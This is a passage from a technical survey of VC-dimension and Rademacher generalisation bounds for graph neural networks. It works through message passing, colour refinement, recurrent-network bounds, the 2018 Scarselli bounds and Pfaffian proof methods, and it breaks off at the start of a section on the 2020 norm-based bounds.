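# VC-dimension and generalisation bounds for graph neural networks, and how they grow with graph size and depth

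## What a generalisation bound for a graph neural network says

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes with edges that join some pairs of them. In a molecule, for example, the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges. Engineers train the network on graphs with known answers, then use it on graphs whose answers they don't know. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse the network can do on new graphs than on the training graphs.

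Graphs vary in size, a complication that most other data do not have. An image classifier usually receives inputs of one fixed size, while a single collection of molecules may hold graphs of ten nodes and graphs of a hundred. One of the earliest bounds for graph neural networks, published by Franco Scarselli, Ah Chung Tsoi and Markus Hagenbuchner in 2018, grows with the number of nodes, and a good deal of later work has tried to replace it with something smaller. In *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks*, Vasileiou, Jegelka and colleagues (2025) point out that the bounds are often hard to compare because they use different assumptions, architectures and parameters, and that theorists have paid much more attention to which functions these networks can compute than to how well they generalise.

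### The message-passing layer

A message-passing graph neural network (GNN, from here on) begins with a vector of q attributes at every node, such as the type of an atom. Each layer then replaces every node's vector by a new one, which depends on the node's old vector and on the old vectors of its neighbours. In the version that serves as the standard example here, layer t computes

$$h_v^{(t)}=\sigma\Big(W_1^{(t)}h_v^{(t-1)}+W_2^{(t)}\sum_{w\in N(v)}h_w^{(t-1)}+b^{(t)}\Big).$$

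N(v) is the set of neighbours of node v. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the bias vector b. The activation σ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each coordinate separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. After the last of the L layers, a sum readout adds up the vectors of all the nodes, and a final linear step turns the total into a score. Morris, Geerts and colleagues (2023) analyse this layer in *WL meet VC*. The basic form in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural* (Morris, Ritzert and colleagues, 2018) is the same but without the bias.

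Ethanol without its hydrogen atoms makes a convenient example, since it is a path of three nodes: carbon, carbon, oxygen. Let a carbon have the vector (1, 0) and an oxygen (0, 1), take ReLU as the activation, and choose

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad b=\begin{pmatrix}0\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

One layer then gives:

| Node | Own vector | Sum of neighbours | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
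|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer carbon | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, −1) | (2, 0) |
| Middle carbon | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Oxygen | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The readout sums the last column, giving (4, 1). If the final step takes the first coordinate and subtracts twice the second, then 1, the score is 4 − 2 − 1 = 1. A classifier that outputs "yes" for positive scores therefore outputs "yes" here.

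The two carbons started with equal vectors and finished with different ones because only the middle carbon has an oxygen next to it. The outer carbon's vector does not yet depend on the oxygen, but it would after a second layer. After L layers, a node's vector depends on everything within L steps of it and nothing further away. Renumbering the atoms would not change the result, since a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

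This small network has 13 trainable parameters: four in each matrix, two in the bias and three in the final step. A network with L layers, in which every vector (including the input attributes) has width d, has P = d(2dL + L + 1) + 1 parameters, or 41,345 for five layers of width 64. The number of nodes n does not appear in the formula, so graph size can enter a bound only through the computation. For example, the same 13 parameters would process a protein with thousands of atoms, but the readout would add up thousands of vectors instead of three.

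Some variants take the mean or the maximum over the neighbours instead of the sum. The original GNN of 2009 repeats one update until the vectors reach a fixed point, rather than stacking L separate layers.

People use GNNs for two kinds of task. Graph classification assigns one label to a whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic, and uses the readout. Node prediction assigns a label to each node, such as the political affiliation of each member of a social network, and applies the final step to each node's vector. In graph classification, a training example is a graph with its label. Training examples are harder to define in node prediction because the nodes of one graph are not independent of one another. Many authors treat node prediction in the transductive setting, where the whole graph is visible from the start and only some labels are missing. The definitions below are for graph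 classification with two classes.

### The gap, and why one fixed function is not enough

Suppose we draw m labelled graphs independently from an unknown probability distribution. A network's training error is the fraction of these graphs that it misclassifies. Its expected error is the probability that it misclassifies a new graph from the same distribution. The generalisation gap is the expected error minus the training error.

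Both errors are defined for graphs from the same distribution, so a bound that grows with n limits the gap between them when training and testing both use graphs of up to n nodes. It gives no guarantee for training on small molecules and testing on large ones. That is out-of-distribution generalisation, a separate problem with its own theory.

If the network were fixed before anyone drew the data, the gap would be easy to bound. Each training graph would be like one toss of a biased coin, with the expected error as the bias, and the training error would be the observed frequency. Hoeffding's inequality says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the frequency lies within

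$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

of the bias. (Logarithms are natural throughout.) With 10,000 graphs and δ = 0.05 this is 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points, whatever the size of the graphs or the depth of the network.

This argument fails for a trained network, because training uses the data to choose the network. If 1,024 classifiers each label ten training graphs by tossing a fair coin, any one of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent. When that happens, an algorithm that selects the best performer returns a classifier with a training error of zero and an expected error of one half. Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi give the extreme case in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*. A class that contains every possible function contains one that agrees with the label on every training example and disagrees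 everywhere else, so its gap is 1. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each function separately. But the samples on which training error is far from expected error differ from function to function, and a large enough class has some function for which the actual sample is one of them.

The standard remedy is to bound the gap for all functions in the class at once, so that it no longer matters which of them training picks. For a class of N functions this is simple. The probability that at least one of N bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, and the bound becomes

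$$\sqrt{\frac{\log N+\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The bound depends on the number of classifiers only through its logarithm, so with 10,000 graphs, a free choice among a million classifiers still leaves a gap of at most 2.9 percentage points. A GNN with real-valued weights belongs to an infinite class, for which the formula gives no finite bound. Counting only the weights that a computer can store makes the class finite, but 41,345 parameters of 32 bits each still allow 2 to the power of 1.3 million networks. The formula then gives 6.8, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

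### Shattering and VC dimension

In the 1960s, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a better way to measure the size of a class, which is to count the different labellings it can produce on a sample. Two networks that give the same answers on all the training graphs have the same training error, so they don't need to be counted separately. On m graphs, a class can produce at most 2^m labellings, even if the class is infinite. A class shatters a set of graphs if, for every way of assigning 0 or 1 to each graph in the set, some classifier in the class gives exactly those answers. The VC dimension of the class, D, is the size of the largest set it can shatter.

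The class of rules "answer 1 if the number of nodes lies between a and b, otherwise 0", with a and b free, has D = 2. Two molecules with 5 and 9 atoms form a shattered set because an interval can contain both sizes, either one alone, or neither. No three molecules can be shattered. If their sizes all differ, as with 5, 9 and 12 atoms, no interval contains the smallest and largest sizes but leaves out the middle one. If two molecules have the same size, every rule gives them the same label. This example applies to graphs the textbook case of intervals on a line, which Mohri uses in the lecture *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets*.

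The rule has two parameters and VC dimension 2, but the two numbers can differ. The functions sign(sin(tx)) have a single parameter, t, yet the class has infinite VC dimension, because a wave that oscillates fast enough can produce any labelling of suitably placed points. Counting a GNN's parameters is therefore not enough to determine its VC dimension, and every bound on it needs an argument about what the network computes.

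A finite VC dimension matters because of what happens on samples larger than D. On ten molecules of different sizes the interval rule produces 56 of the 1,024 conceivable labellings. In general, by a result known as Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension D produces at most (em/D)^D labellings of m examples once m is at least D. This number grows like a power of m, whereas 2^m grows exponentially, so its logarithm becomes small compared with m. The resulting inequality is the one on which all the VC results for GNNs rely. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

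$$\text{expected error}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{2D\log(em/D)}{m}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The expected error depends on all possible graphs, not just the m in the sample. To prove the bound, we therefore imagine a second sample of m graphs (a "ghost sample") and show that a large difference between expected and training error would usually produce a large difference between the error rates on the two samples. This leaves only 2m graphs to consider, which the class can label in only finitely many ways, so the argument for N functions applies with the number of labellings as N. This proof gives somewhat larger constants than those above, which come from the proof using Rademacher complexity described below.

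When m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the two terms for D = 10 are 0.126 and 0.012, so the gap is at most 0.14. This is already a loose guarantee, even though the VC dimension is only a thousandth of the sample size. For D = 9,000 the sum is 1.42, which is vacuous. The first term depends only on the ratio of D to m, and it passes 1 when D reaches about 19 per cent of m. If the five-layer network with 41,345 parameters had a VC dimension only equal to its number of parameters, the bound would be vacuous for any training set of fewer than about 220,000 graphs.

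VC dimension is still relevant, because a large D means that learning can go wrong. Martin Anthony and Peter Bartlett proved a converse to the guarantee, which Mohri also presents: for every learning algorithm there is some distribution on which, with probability at least 1/64, the trained classifier's expected error exceeds that of the best classifier in the class by more than √(D/(320m)). But the guarantee and its converse both concern the worst distribution, so they don't establish whether learning goes wrong on the molecules that chemists collect.

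### Rademacher complexity

One way to make a bound depend on the data is to ask how well the class can fit pure noise on the sample at hand. Let the classifiers output +1 or −1, fix the training graphs G₁, …, G_m, and attach to each a random sign εᵢ, plus or minus with equal probability. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class H is the best agreement that any classifier in H reaches with these signs, averaged over the signs:

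$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(H)=\mathbb E_\varepsilon\Big[\sup_{f\in H}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\varepsilon_i f(G_i)\Big].$$

Averaging this over samples as well gives the Rademacher complexity 𝔑ₘ(H). A class with a single function has complexity zero, since one function agrees with random signs half of the time. A class that shatters the sample matches every choice of signs and has complexity 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in H satisfies

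$$\text{expected error}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\mathfrak R_m(H)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The bound also holds with the empirical complexity in place of 𝔑ₘ(H) if the last term is changed to 3√(log(2/δ)/(2m)). Every term on the right is then determined by the sample. Many papers put a factor of 2 in front of the complexity because they use functions with values 0 and 1, whose complexity is half that of functions with values ±1, so the two forms of the bound agree.

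The random signs come from the ghost sample. A training graph and its ghost counterpart come from the same distribution, so swapping them changes nothing on average, but it flips the sign of the difference between their errors. Inserting random signs therefore leaves the expectation unchanged and turns the largest gap over the class into the class's correlation with noise.

Unlike VC dimension, Rademacher complexity depends on the distribution of the data. Suppose that every molecule in a collection has exactly 20 atoms. The interval rule must then give them all the same answer, and its Rademacher complexity on 100 such molecules is about 0.08. Its VC dimension is still 2, because molecules of other sizes exist, and the corresponding term of the VC inequality is 0.44. In this form, the Rademacher bound is never worse than the VC bound. A lemma of Pascal Massart shows that the complexity is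 at most √(2 log N/m) when the class produces at most N labellings of m examples, and bounding N with Sauer's lemma recovers the VC inequality with the same constants.

Both inequalities cover every network in the class, and neither accounts for how gradient descent chooses among them. In *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks*, Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar (2026) see this as the reason such bounds are loose and do not explain how trained GNNs behave. The criticism is fair, but a loose bound can still correctly identify which properties of the graphs matter.

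### Colour refinement and the limit it sets

The labellings a GNN can produce are restricted, whatever its weights, width or depth. The restriction comes from colour refinement, an older procedure also known as the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman algorithm, or 1-WL. Computer scientists use it to test whether two graphs are the same up to a renumbering of their nodes.

The procedure starts by colouring each node by its attribute, or all nodes the same if they have no attributes. In each round, two nodes receive the same new colour exactly when they had the same old colour and their neighbours had the same multiset of old colours (a collection in which repetitions count). The procedure stops when a round produces no additional colours, which happens after at most n rounds. To compare two graphs, one runs it on both in parallel. If at some round a colour occurs more often in one graph than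 in the other, the graphs are different.

On a path of five nodes without attributes it runs as follows.

- At the start all five nodes are white.
- In round 1 the two end nodes have one white neighbour and the three inner nodes have two. The ends turn red and the inner nodes blue.
- In round 2 the middle node has two blue neighbours, while the nodes on either side of it have one red and one blue. The middle node turns green and its two neighbours stay together in a colour of their own, as do the ends.
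- Round 3 splits nothing further, and the procedure stops with three colours.

In a cycle of five nodes, every node has two white neighbours in round 1, so all the nodes share one colour in every round. The procedure therefore distinguishes the cycle from the path after one round.

A cycle of ten nodes and a pair of separate cycles of five are different graphs, since only the first is connected. But every node in either graph has exactly two neighbours, so all nodes always share the same colour, and both graphs end with ten nodes of that colour. Ayday and colleagues use this pair to show the limits of GNNs, and the layer defined above shows why a GNN cannot distinguish the two graphs. If every node starts with the same vector h, every node in either graph computes σ(W₁h + 2W₂h + b). The vectors are again all equal, so they stay equal after the next layer, and the readout is ten times the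 same vector for both graphs.

The same proof shows in general that no message-passing GNN can separate two graphs that colour refinement cannot separate. Suppose that after t − 1 rounds, nodes of equal colour have equal vectors. If two nodes have the same colour after round t, they had the same colour after round t − 1, and their neighbours had the same colours, counted with repetitions. Layer t therefore receives the same inputs for both nodes and gives them the same vector. *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural* (2018) and *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) prove this result independently. Both also prove a converse, that a GNN with suitable weights and enough width can separate everything that colour refinement separates. Xu and colleagues show that the converse can fail for networks that take the average or maximum over neighbours.

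How much the restriction matters depends on the graphs. Colour refinement distinguishes any two different trees, and it succeeds with high probability on graphs drawn uniformly at random (Jegelka, 2022, *Theory of Graph Neural Networks*). It fails on regular graphs, in which every node has the same number of neighbours. GNNs have the same limits. Without extra attributes, they cannot in general determine the length of a graph's shortest cycle or its diameter, or count its triangles. This is a drawback in chemistry, where rings and other small groups of atoms often determine how a molecule behaves.

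The restriction has the opposite effect on generalisation. Every GNN gives the ten-cycle and the pair of five-cycles the same label, just as the interval rule gives the same label to two molecules of equal size, so GNNs cannot shatter any set that contains both. If a training set contains both with different labels, no GNN can reach zero training error on it.

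## The first VC bounds, from recurrent networks to graphs, 1995 to 2018

A VC bound for a GNN has to limit how many labellings of a sample the network can produce as its parameters vary. Mathematicians found ways to do this for ordinary neural networks in the 1990s, and the first GNN bounds reuse their methods. These methods all swap the roles of inputs and parameters. For a GNN, they hold a sample of m graphs fixed and treat the network's output on each graph as a function of the P parameters.

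### Counting the signs of polynomials

Suppose a network has a single parameter θ, and its output on each graph is a polynomial in θ of degree at most r. The network labels a graph 1 where the polynomial is positive and 0 elsewhere. Each polynomial has at most r roots, so the polynomials for m graphs have at most mr roots in total, which divide the line of possible θ values into at most mr + 1 intervals. No polynomial changes sign inside an interval, so every θ in it gives the same labels. The roots and intervals together give at most 2mr + 1 labellings, but shattering m graphs requires 2^m. For r = 10, seven graphs need 128 labellings, which is within the limit of 141, but eight need 256, which exceeds the limit of 161, so the VC dimension is at most 7. This argument does not apply to the class sign(sin(tx)), because a sine wave has infinitely many roots.

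Goldberg and Jerrum (1995), in *Bounding the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Concept Classes Parameterized by Real Numbers*, carried the argument over to any number of parameters. The outputs now vanish on surfaces in P-dimensional space, and the surfaces cut the space into regions. By a classical theorem of algebraic geometry, m polynomials of degree r in P variables have at most (8erm/P)^P patterns of signs when m is at least P. A network that shatters m graphs needs 2^m patterns, and comparing the two numbers gives

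$$D\le 2P\log_2(8er).$$

The degree enters only through its logarithm, so a network can compute polynomials of enormous degree and still have a modest VC dimension.

A second theorem of Goldberg and Jerrum covers functions made of polynomial pieces, such as ReLU, which has two. If an algorithm can compute the label with t arithmetic operations and comparisons, the VC dimension is O(Pt), meaning at most a fixed multiple of Pt. Each comparison splits the calculation into two branches, so t steps can produce 2^t branches, and t multiplications can raise the degree to 2^t. The bound depends on the logarithms of these two numbers, which are proportional to t.

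Neither theorem applies to the logistic sigmoid, σ(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)), because it contains an exponential. Karpinski and Macintyre's *Polynomial Bounds for VC Dimension of Sigmoidal and General Pfaffian Neural Networks* (1997) gave the first polynomial bound for networks with this activation. The VC dimension is O((PH)²), where H is the number of units, meaning places where the network applies the activation. The bound for sigmoidal GNNs comes from the same method.

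### Sequences, where length enters

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and applies the same parameters at every step. If u(t) is the item at step t, the network's state changes by

$$x(t+1)=\sigma\big(Ax(t)+Bu(t)\big),$$

and the label depends on the state after the last of the k items. A sequence is a path of k nodes with a direction, so recurrent networks already pose the problem that GNNs pose in general: the number of parameters is fixed, but the amount of computation grows with the input.

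Koiran and Sontag (1996), in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Recurrent Neural Networks*, obtained upper bounds by unfolding the network in time. Over k steps, a recurrent network with N units performs the same computation as a feedforward network with kN units whose layers all share their parameters. Karpinski and Macintyre's theorem still applies when parameters are shared, so the number of parameters P stays the same while the number of units becomes kN. The bound is O((P·kN)²), which is O(P⁴k²) because N is at most a constant multiple of P.

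Other activations give smaller rates. A polynomial activation of degree 2 or more multiplies the degree of the output at every step, so the degree is exponential in k. Its logarithm is therefore proportional to k, and the VC dimension is O(Pk). With a linear activation, each step adds one to the degree, which gives O(P log k). For piecewise polynomial activations, k steps take on the order of kP operations, and Goldberg and Jerrum's second theorem gives O(P²k).

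Koiran and Sontag show that the VC-dimension itself can grow with k, so the growth in the bound does not come only from unfolding, which ignores parameter sharing between layers when it counts units and operations. They store a long string of binary digits in each of several parameters and feed the network sequences that are zero except for one entry. The entry's value selects one of the stored numbers, and its position selects a digit. At every step the network doubles each stored number and removes the leading digit, which brings the next digit to the front. When the nonzero entry arrives, the network returns the current digit of the selected number as the label.

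The digits can take any values, so every labelling of these sequences is possible. For example, a network with 142 parameters can store ten numbers. On sequences of length 102, it uses 100 digits of each number and shatters 1,000 sequences, with the last two steps used to finish the calculation. In general, the VC dimension is at least a fixed multiple of Pk. This lower bound holds for both sigmoids and nonlinear polynomials, and for the polynomials it matches the upper bound.

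The construction needs parameters with about as many binary digits as the sequence has items. On a computer that stores each parameter in 32 bits, the 142 parameters allow at most 2^4,544 different networks, so they cannot shatter more than 4,544 sequences, whatever their length. The growth with k therefore holds for networks with real-valued parameters but must stop on such a computer.

Because the lower bound grows with k, no finite bound can cover sequences of every length. Hammer (1999), in *On the Learnability of Recursive Data*, states that the VC dimension of recurrent networks is infinite in general, but that bounds exist for restricted inputs. The same is true of folding networks, which extend recurrent networks from sequences to trees. The VC bounds for GNNs therefore assume a maximum number of nodes n.

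### The original graph neural network

Scarselli, Tsoi and Hagenbuchner (2018), in *The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of graph and recursive neural networks*, took these methods from sequences to graphs. Their GNN is the model of 2009, which has no separate layers. As *Generalization Analysis of Message Passing Neural Networks on Large Random Graphs* (2022) restates it, the state h of every node has to satisfy

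$$h_v=\sum_{w\in N(v)}\Phi(x_v,h_w,x_w),$$

where x stands for the attributes of a node and Φ is a small feedforward network. A second feedforward network g then computes the output at node v from x_v and h_v.

The states appear on both sides of the equation, so each node's state depends on its neighbours' states, and theirs depend on it. To guarantee a unique solution, the model's designers required the update to be a contraction, a map that brings any two sets of states closer together. Repeating the update from any starting point converges to that solution, called the fixed point.

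On the ethanol molecule, the path carbon, carbon, oxygen, let the single attribute be 1 for oxygen and 0 for carbon, and let Φ = x_w + b·h_w with b = 1/4. Starting from zero, the states develop like this:

| Round | Outer carbon | Middle carbon | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.125 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.281 | 1.125 | 0.281 |
| Fixed point | 2/7 ≈ 0.286 | 8/7 ≈ 1.143 | 2/7 ≈ 0.286 |

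No node here has more than two neighbours, so each round at least halves the largest difference from the fixed point. The outer carbon and the oxygen end with equal states, but g also receives their attributes, so it can still give them different outputs.

In the 2018 setting, a training example is a graph with one designated node and the correct answer for that node. For instance, each graph could be a molecule in which a chemist has examined one atom. If the answer is a class, the VC inequality applies directly, with m as the number of graph-and-node pairs. Each pair is drawn separately from the distribution, so the dependence between nodes of the same graph is not a problem.

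### The bounds of 2018

Scarselli and colleagues found that the upper bounds for GNNs are comparable to those for recurrent networks. The table gives the rates collected in *VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions* (D'Inverno, Bianchini and Scarselli, 2024).

| Activation | Feedforward network | Recurrent network, k items | Original GNN, n nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
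| Polynomial | O(P log P) | O(Pk) | O(P log n) |
| Piecewise polynomial | O(P²) | O(P²k) | O(P² n log n) |
| tanh, logistic sigmoid | O(P⁴) | O(P⁴k²) | O(P⁴n²) |

The last rate for GNNs also holds for the arctangent. For sigmoidal networks, the bound grows with the number of nodes in a graph exactly as it grows with the number of items in a sequence. In the proofs, the bound depends on how often the network applies its activation, and a graph of n nodes and a sequence of n items both need n copies of the same units. The edges determine which states enter which equation but don't change the number of copies. Vasileiou and colleagues remark that nobody initially expected such a close resemblance, because the computation on a graph is much more complicated.

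The O(P log n) entry for polynomial activations is consistent with the O(P log k) bound for linear recurrent networks, because the contraction requirement forces a polynomial update to be linear in the states. The update must bring all states closer together, however far apart they start, and terms of higher degree grow too fast to allow this. Without the requirement, the entry would conflict with the results for nonlinear polynomial recurrent networks, since a sequence is a special kind of graph and these networks have a VC dimension proportional to Pk, which is much larger than P log k.

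The ethanol example shows where the logarithm comes from. With b left free, the fixed point is

$$h_{\text{middle}}=\frac{1}{1-2b^2},\qquad h_{\text{outer}}=h_{\text{oxygen}}=\frac{b}{1-2b^2}.$$

Each state is a ratio of two polynomials in the parameter. On a graph of n nodes, Cramer's rule for linear equations gives such ratios with degree at most about n. The denominator is positive as long as the update is a contraction, so the label depends only on the sign of a polynomial of degree about n. Goldberg and Jerrum's formula then bounds the VC-dimension by about 2P log₂(8en).

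The analysis is more complicated for a piecewise polynomial activation, because each unit at each node may be on any piece of the activation, and a change of piece at one node changes the equations for the others. There can be about Pn such units, and each comparison that determines a unit's piece may divide the parameter space further. By the reasoning of the second theorem, this accounts for the factor of P²n in the published bound, which also has a factor of log n.

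### Functions that behave like polynomials

For the sigmoid, the proof needs a substitute for the fact that polynomials have a limited number of roots. Askold Khovanskii's theory of Pfaffian functions provides one. A Pfaffian chain is a list of analytic functions f₁, …, f_ℓ in which every derivative of f_j is a polynomial in the variables and in f₁, …, f_j. A Pfaffian function is a polynomial in the variables and the functions of such a chain. Its format is (α, β, ℓ), where α is the largest degree of the polynomials that give the derivatives, β is the degree of the polynomial that defines the function from the chain, and ℓ is the length of the chain.

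The logistic sigmoid satisfies σ′ = σ(1 − σ). Its derivative is a polynomial of degree 2 in σ, so the chain consists of σ alone and the format is (2, 1, 1). Tanh has the same format because its derivative is 1 − tanh². The derivative of the arctangent, f = 1/(1 + x²), is not a polynomial, so f has to come first in the chain. The derivative of f is −2xf², a polynomial of degree 3 in x and f, so the arctangent has the format (3, 1, 2).

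The sine does not fit the Pfaffian definition. Its derivative is the cosine, whose derivative is minus the sine, so each would have to come before the other. Khovanskii proved that the format of a system of Pfaffian equations limits the number of connected pieces in its solution set. The sine has infinitely many separate roots, so it could not satisfy any such limit.

### The proof for sigmoidal networks

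D'Inverno and colleagues write out the argument in full for networks with separate layers, and describe it as the reasoning that Karpinski and Macintyre introduced and Scarselli and colleagues applied to the original GNN. A small fixed-point network is enough to follow it. Let each node have one attribute and one state, and let

$$h_v=\sigma\Big(a\,x_v+b\sum_{w\in N(v)}h_w+c\Big),\qquad o=\sigma(e\,h_v+f\,x_v+g),$$

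where the second equation applies to the designated node only. This is slightly simpler than the model of 2009 because the sum is inside the activation. The network has P = 6 parameters, and on a graph of n nodes it has H = n + 1 units.

**Writing the computation as equations.** Following Karpinski and Macintyre, the proof treats the output of every unit at every node as a separate variable. For each unit at each node, an equation sets the output minus σ(…) equal to zero. Further equations set the attributes to their given values. Let s be the total number of equations, which is 2n + 1 for this network. Using separate variables suits the fixed-point model because its states depend on one another in a circle, so no ordering of the nodes lets each state be computed from earlier ones alone. As separate variables, the states only have to satisfy the equations together.

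The expression inside σ is a polynomial of degree 3, because its highest-degree terms are products of a parameter, a neighbour's state and a variable that is 1 if the edge exists and 0 otherwise. Putting such a polynomial into the logistic sigmoid gives a Pfaffian function of format (8, 1, 1). Larger graphs produce more equations, but the degrees 8 and 1 stay the same, since no equation contains a sigmoid of a sigmoid.

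**Cutting up the parameter space.** With the sample fixed, the equations define surfaces in the space of parameters, and the network's labels can change only where the parameters cross a surface. The number of regions between the surfaces limits the number of labellings, as it did for polynomials. To count the regions, one looks at the places where several surfaces meet. In a space of P dimensions, P surfaces in general position meet in isolated points, so it is enough to consider systems of at most P equations. If the solution set of any such system has at most B connected pieces, Karpinski and Macintyre's theorem states that

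$$D\le 2\log_2 B+P\,(16+2\log_2 s).$$

**Counting the pieces.** For a system of Pfaffian equations with a common chain of length ℓ, the solution set has at most

$$B=2^{\ell(\ell-1)/2+1}\,(\alpha+2\beta-1)^{P-1}\,\big((2P-1)(\alpha+\beta)-2P+2\big)^{\ell}$$

connected pieces. The first factor dominates. It comes from a proof that removes the functions of the chain one at a time and roughly doubles the degree of the remaining equations with each removal. The doublings multiply to 2 to the power 0 + 1 + … + (ℓ − 1), which is 2^(ℓ(ℓ−1)/2).

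The remaining quantity is the length of the chain. Each of the P equations may come from a different graph in the sample, and every graph contributes its own H sigmoids. The common chain can therefore have PH functions. With ℓ = PH, the term 2 log₂ B begins with ℓ(ℓ − 1), which is close to P²H², and all the other terms are smaller for large networks. The number of units at each node cannot exceed the number of parameters by more than a constant factor, so H is at most of order Pn. This gives

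$$D=O(P^2H^2)=O\big(P^2\cdot(Pn)^2\big)=O(P^4n^2).$$

The fourth power of P and the square of n both come from the square of the chain length in log B.

The power of P in the bound depends on how one counts the units. In a network with one hidden layer of width h, P is about h² and each node has about h units, so the bound is of order P²h²n², or P³n². Jegelka states the 2018 result in this form and derives a generalisation gap that grows as h³n/√m, up to logarithmic factors. *Generalization Analysis of Message Passing Neural Networks on Large Random Graphs* starts from P⁴n² and arrives at h⁴n; the only difference is that it replaces the number of units by P.

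The VC bound for a fixed-point model does not depend on the number of rounds needed to reach the fixed point, because the equations describe only the final states, with one set of units for each node. The bound therefore has no depth term, even though one can view the model as a network of infinitely many identical layers. In a network with L separate layers, each layer adds its own units at every node, so the number of units counted in the bound depends on depth.

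### How large the bounds are

The six-parameter network is small enough to put all the terms of the formula together. Removing both sigmoids gives a linear network, to which Goldberg and Jerrum's formula applies with degree n + 1. The table compares the two networks.

| Largest graph | Linear activation | Logistic sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nodes | 106 | about 17,600 |
| 40 nodes | 118 | about 63,700 |

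Replacing the linear activation with the sigmoid adds no parameters, but it multiplies the bound by more than 160 on graphs of 20 nodes. For the sigmoidal network, the VC inequality is vacuous until the training set has more than 90,000 graphs. Doubling the number of nodes then multiplies the bound by 3.6, and for larger networks the factor approaches 4. The inequality depends on the ratio of the VC-dimension D to the number of training examples m, so the same guarantee for graphs twice as large requires about four times as many examples.

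Simply counting the possible networks gives a smaller bound. Six parameters of 32 bits each allow at most 2^192 networks, which cannot shatter more than 192 graphs of any size. The Pfaffian bound for graphs of 20 nodes is about 90 times larger. Its leading term exceeds the counting bound of 32P whenever PH² is greater than 32, as it is for practically every GNN in use. The Pfaffian bound gives new information only about idealised networks with parameters of unlimited precision.

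Even for sigmoidal recurrent networks, the upper bound may be far too large. Koiran and Sontag list the gap between the lower bound of Pk and the upper bound of P⁴k² among their open problems. They thought a tight bound was "probably too much to ask for", since the known bounds for feedforward networks were also far apart, at P² and P⁴. They suggested reducing k² to k as a less ambitious goal. Karpinski and Macintyre, in *Bounding VC-Dimension for Neural Networks*, discuss the obstacle in differential topology to a bound of O(P log P). The lower bound of P² rules out that rate for sigmoidal networks in general, but it leaves room for a large improvement on P⁴.

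Bounds that grow as P⁴ were still standard in 2024. D'Inverno and colleagues list no smaller rate for any sigmoidal network, and their own bound for layered GNNs is also of order P⁴n². They attribute the large difference between these bounds and those for piecewise polynomial activations to the present limits of mathematics, and they acknowledge that their analysis lacks lower bounds.

Some lower bounds for GNNs follow from those for recurrent networks. A GNN that passes messages along edges in only one direction can carry out a recurrent network's computation on a path, so its VC dimension can be at least of order Pn. This argument does not apply directly to the 2009 model, whose state update must be a contraction and so bring states closer together. Koiran and Sontag's network instead doubles its stored numbers at every step, which moves nearby states apart. The known results therefore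 leave open how fast the VC dimension of a contracting sigmoidal GNN grows with graph size.

### Whether larger graphs help

All three of Scarselli and colleagues' bounds grow with n, and a larger VC bound permits a larger gap between training and expected error. Yet they end their abstract by saying that their result suggests the networks' "generalization capability" increases with the number of connected nodes, which is the opposite of what the bounds imply if the term is used in its usual sense. The bounds don't prove that generalisation gets worse either, because the true gap can stay the same while an upper bound on it increases.

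Perhaps they meant capacity, the range of labellings that a network can produce. The abstract introduces VC dimension as an indicator of generalisation capability, so the sentence could have come from assuming that a higher VC dimension means a higher capability. In a later paper, Scarselli, D'Inverno and Bianchini take the usual view that a large VC dimension leads to poor generalisation.

In the 2018 setting, a larger graph does not provide more training examples, because each example has one designated node whatever the graph's size. The sentence therefore can't be defended on the ground that larger graphs have more nodes to learn from. Suppose instead that all n nodes of each graph had labels and counted as independent examples. The sample would grow from m to nm, and the ratio of the VC bound to the sample size would be of order P⁴n/m for sigmoidal networks, P² log n/m for piecewise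 polynomial ones, and P log n/(nm) for polynomial ones. The first two ratios still increase with n, so larger graphs would improve the guarantee only for polynomial activations, and the nodes of one graph are not in fact independent.

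## Rademacher bounds that use degree and weight norms in place of graph size, 2020

The VC bounds of 2018 grow with the number of nodes, n, because their proof counts a separate copy of the network's units at every node. Garg, Jegelka and Jaakkola (2020), in *Generalization and Representational Limits of Graph Neural Networks*, avoided this count and derived a bound that does not contain n. It depends on the maximum degree Δ, the norms of the weight matrices and the margin by which the network classifies its training graphs. They describe it as the first data-dependent generalisation bound for message-passing GNNs.

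### The network and the assumptions

The bound applies to a network whose layers all use the same two weight matrices. Layer t computes

$$h_v^{(t)}=\phi\Big(W_1x_v+W_2\,\rho\Big(\sum_{w\in N(v)}g\big(h_w^{(t-1)}\big)\Big)\Big),$$

where x_v is the attribute vector of node v, and φ, ρ and g are fixed nonlinear functions. The node's own previous vector does not appear. Its original attributes enter again at every layer instead. The vectors start at zero, so the first layer computes φ(W₁x_v), and the neighbours begin to matter in the second. Attribute vectors and node vectors both have width d.

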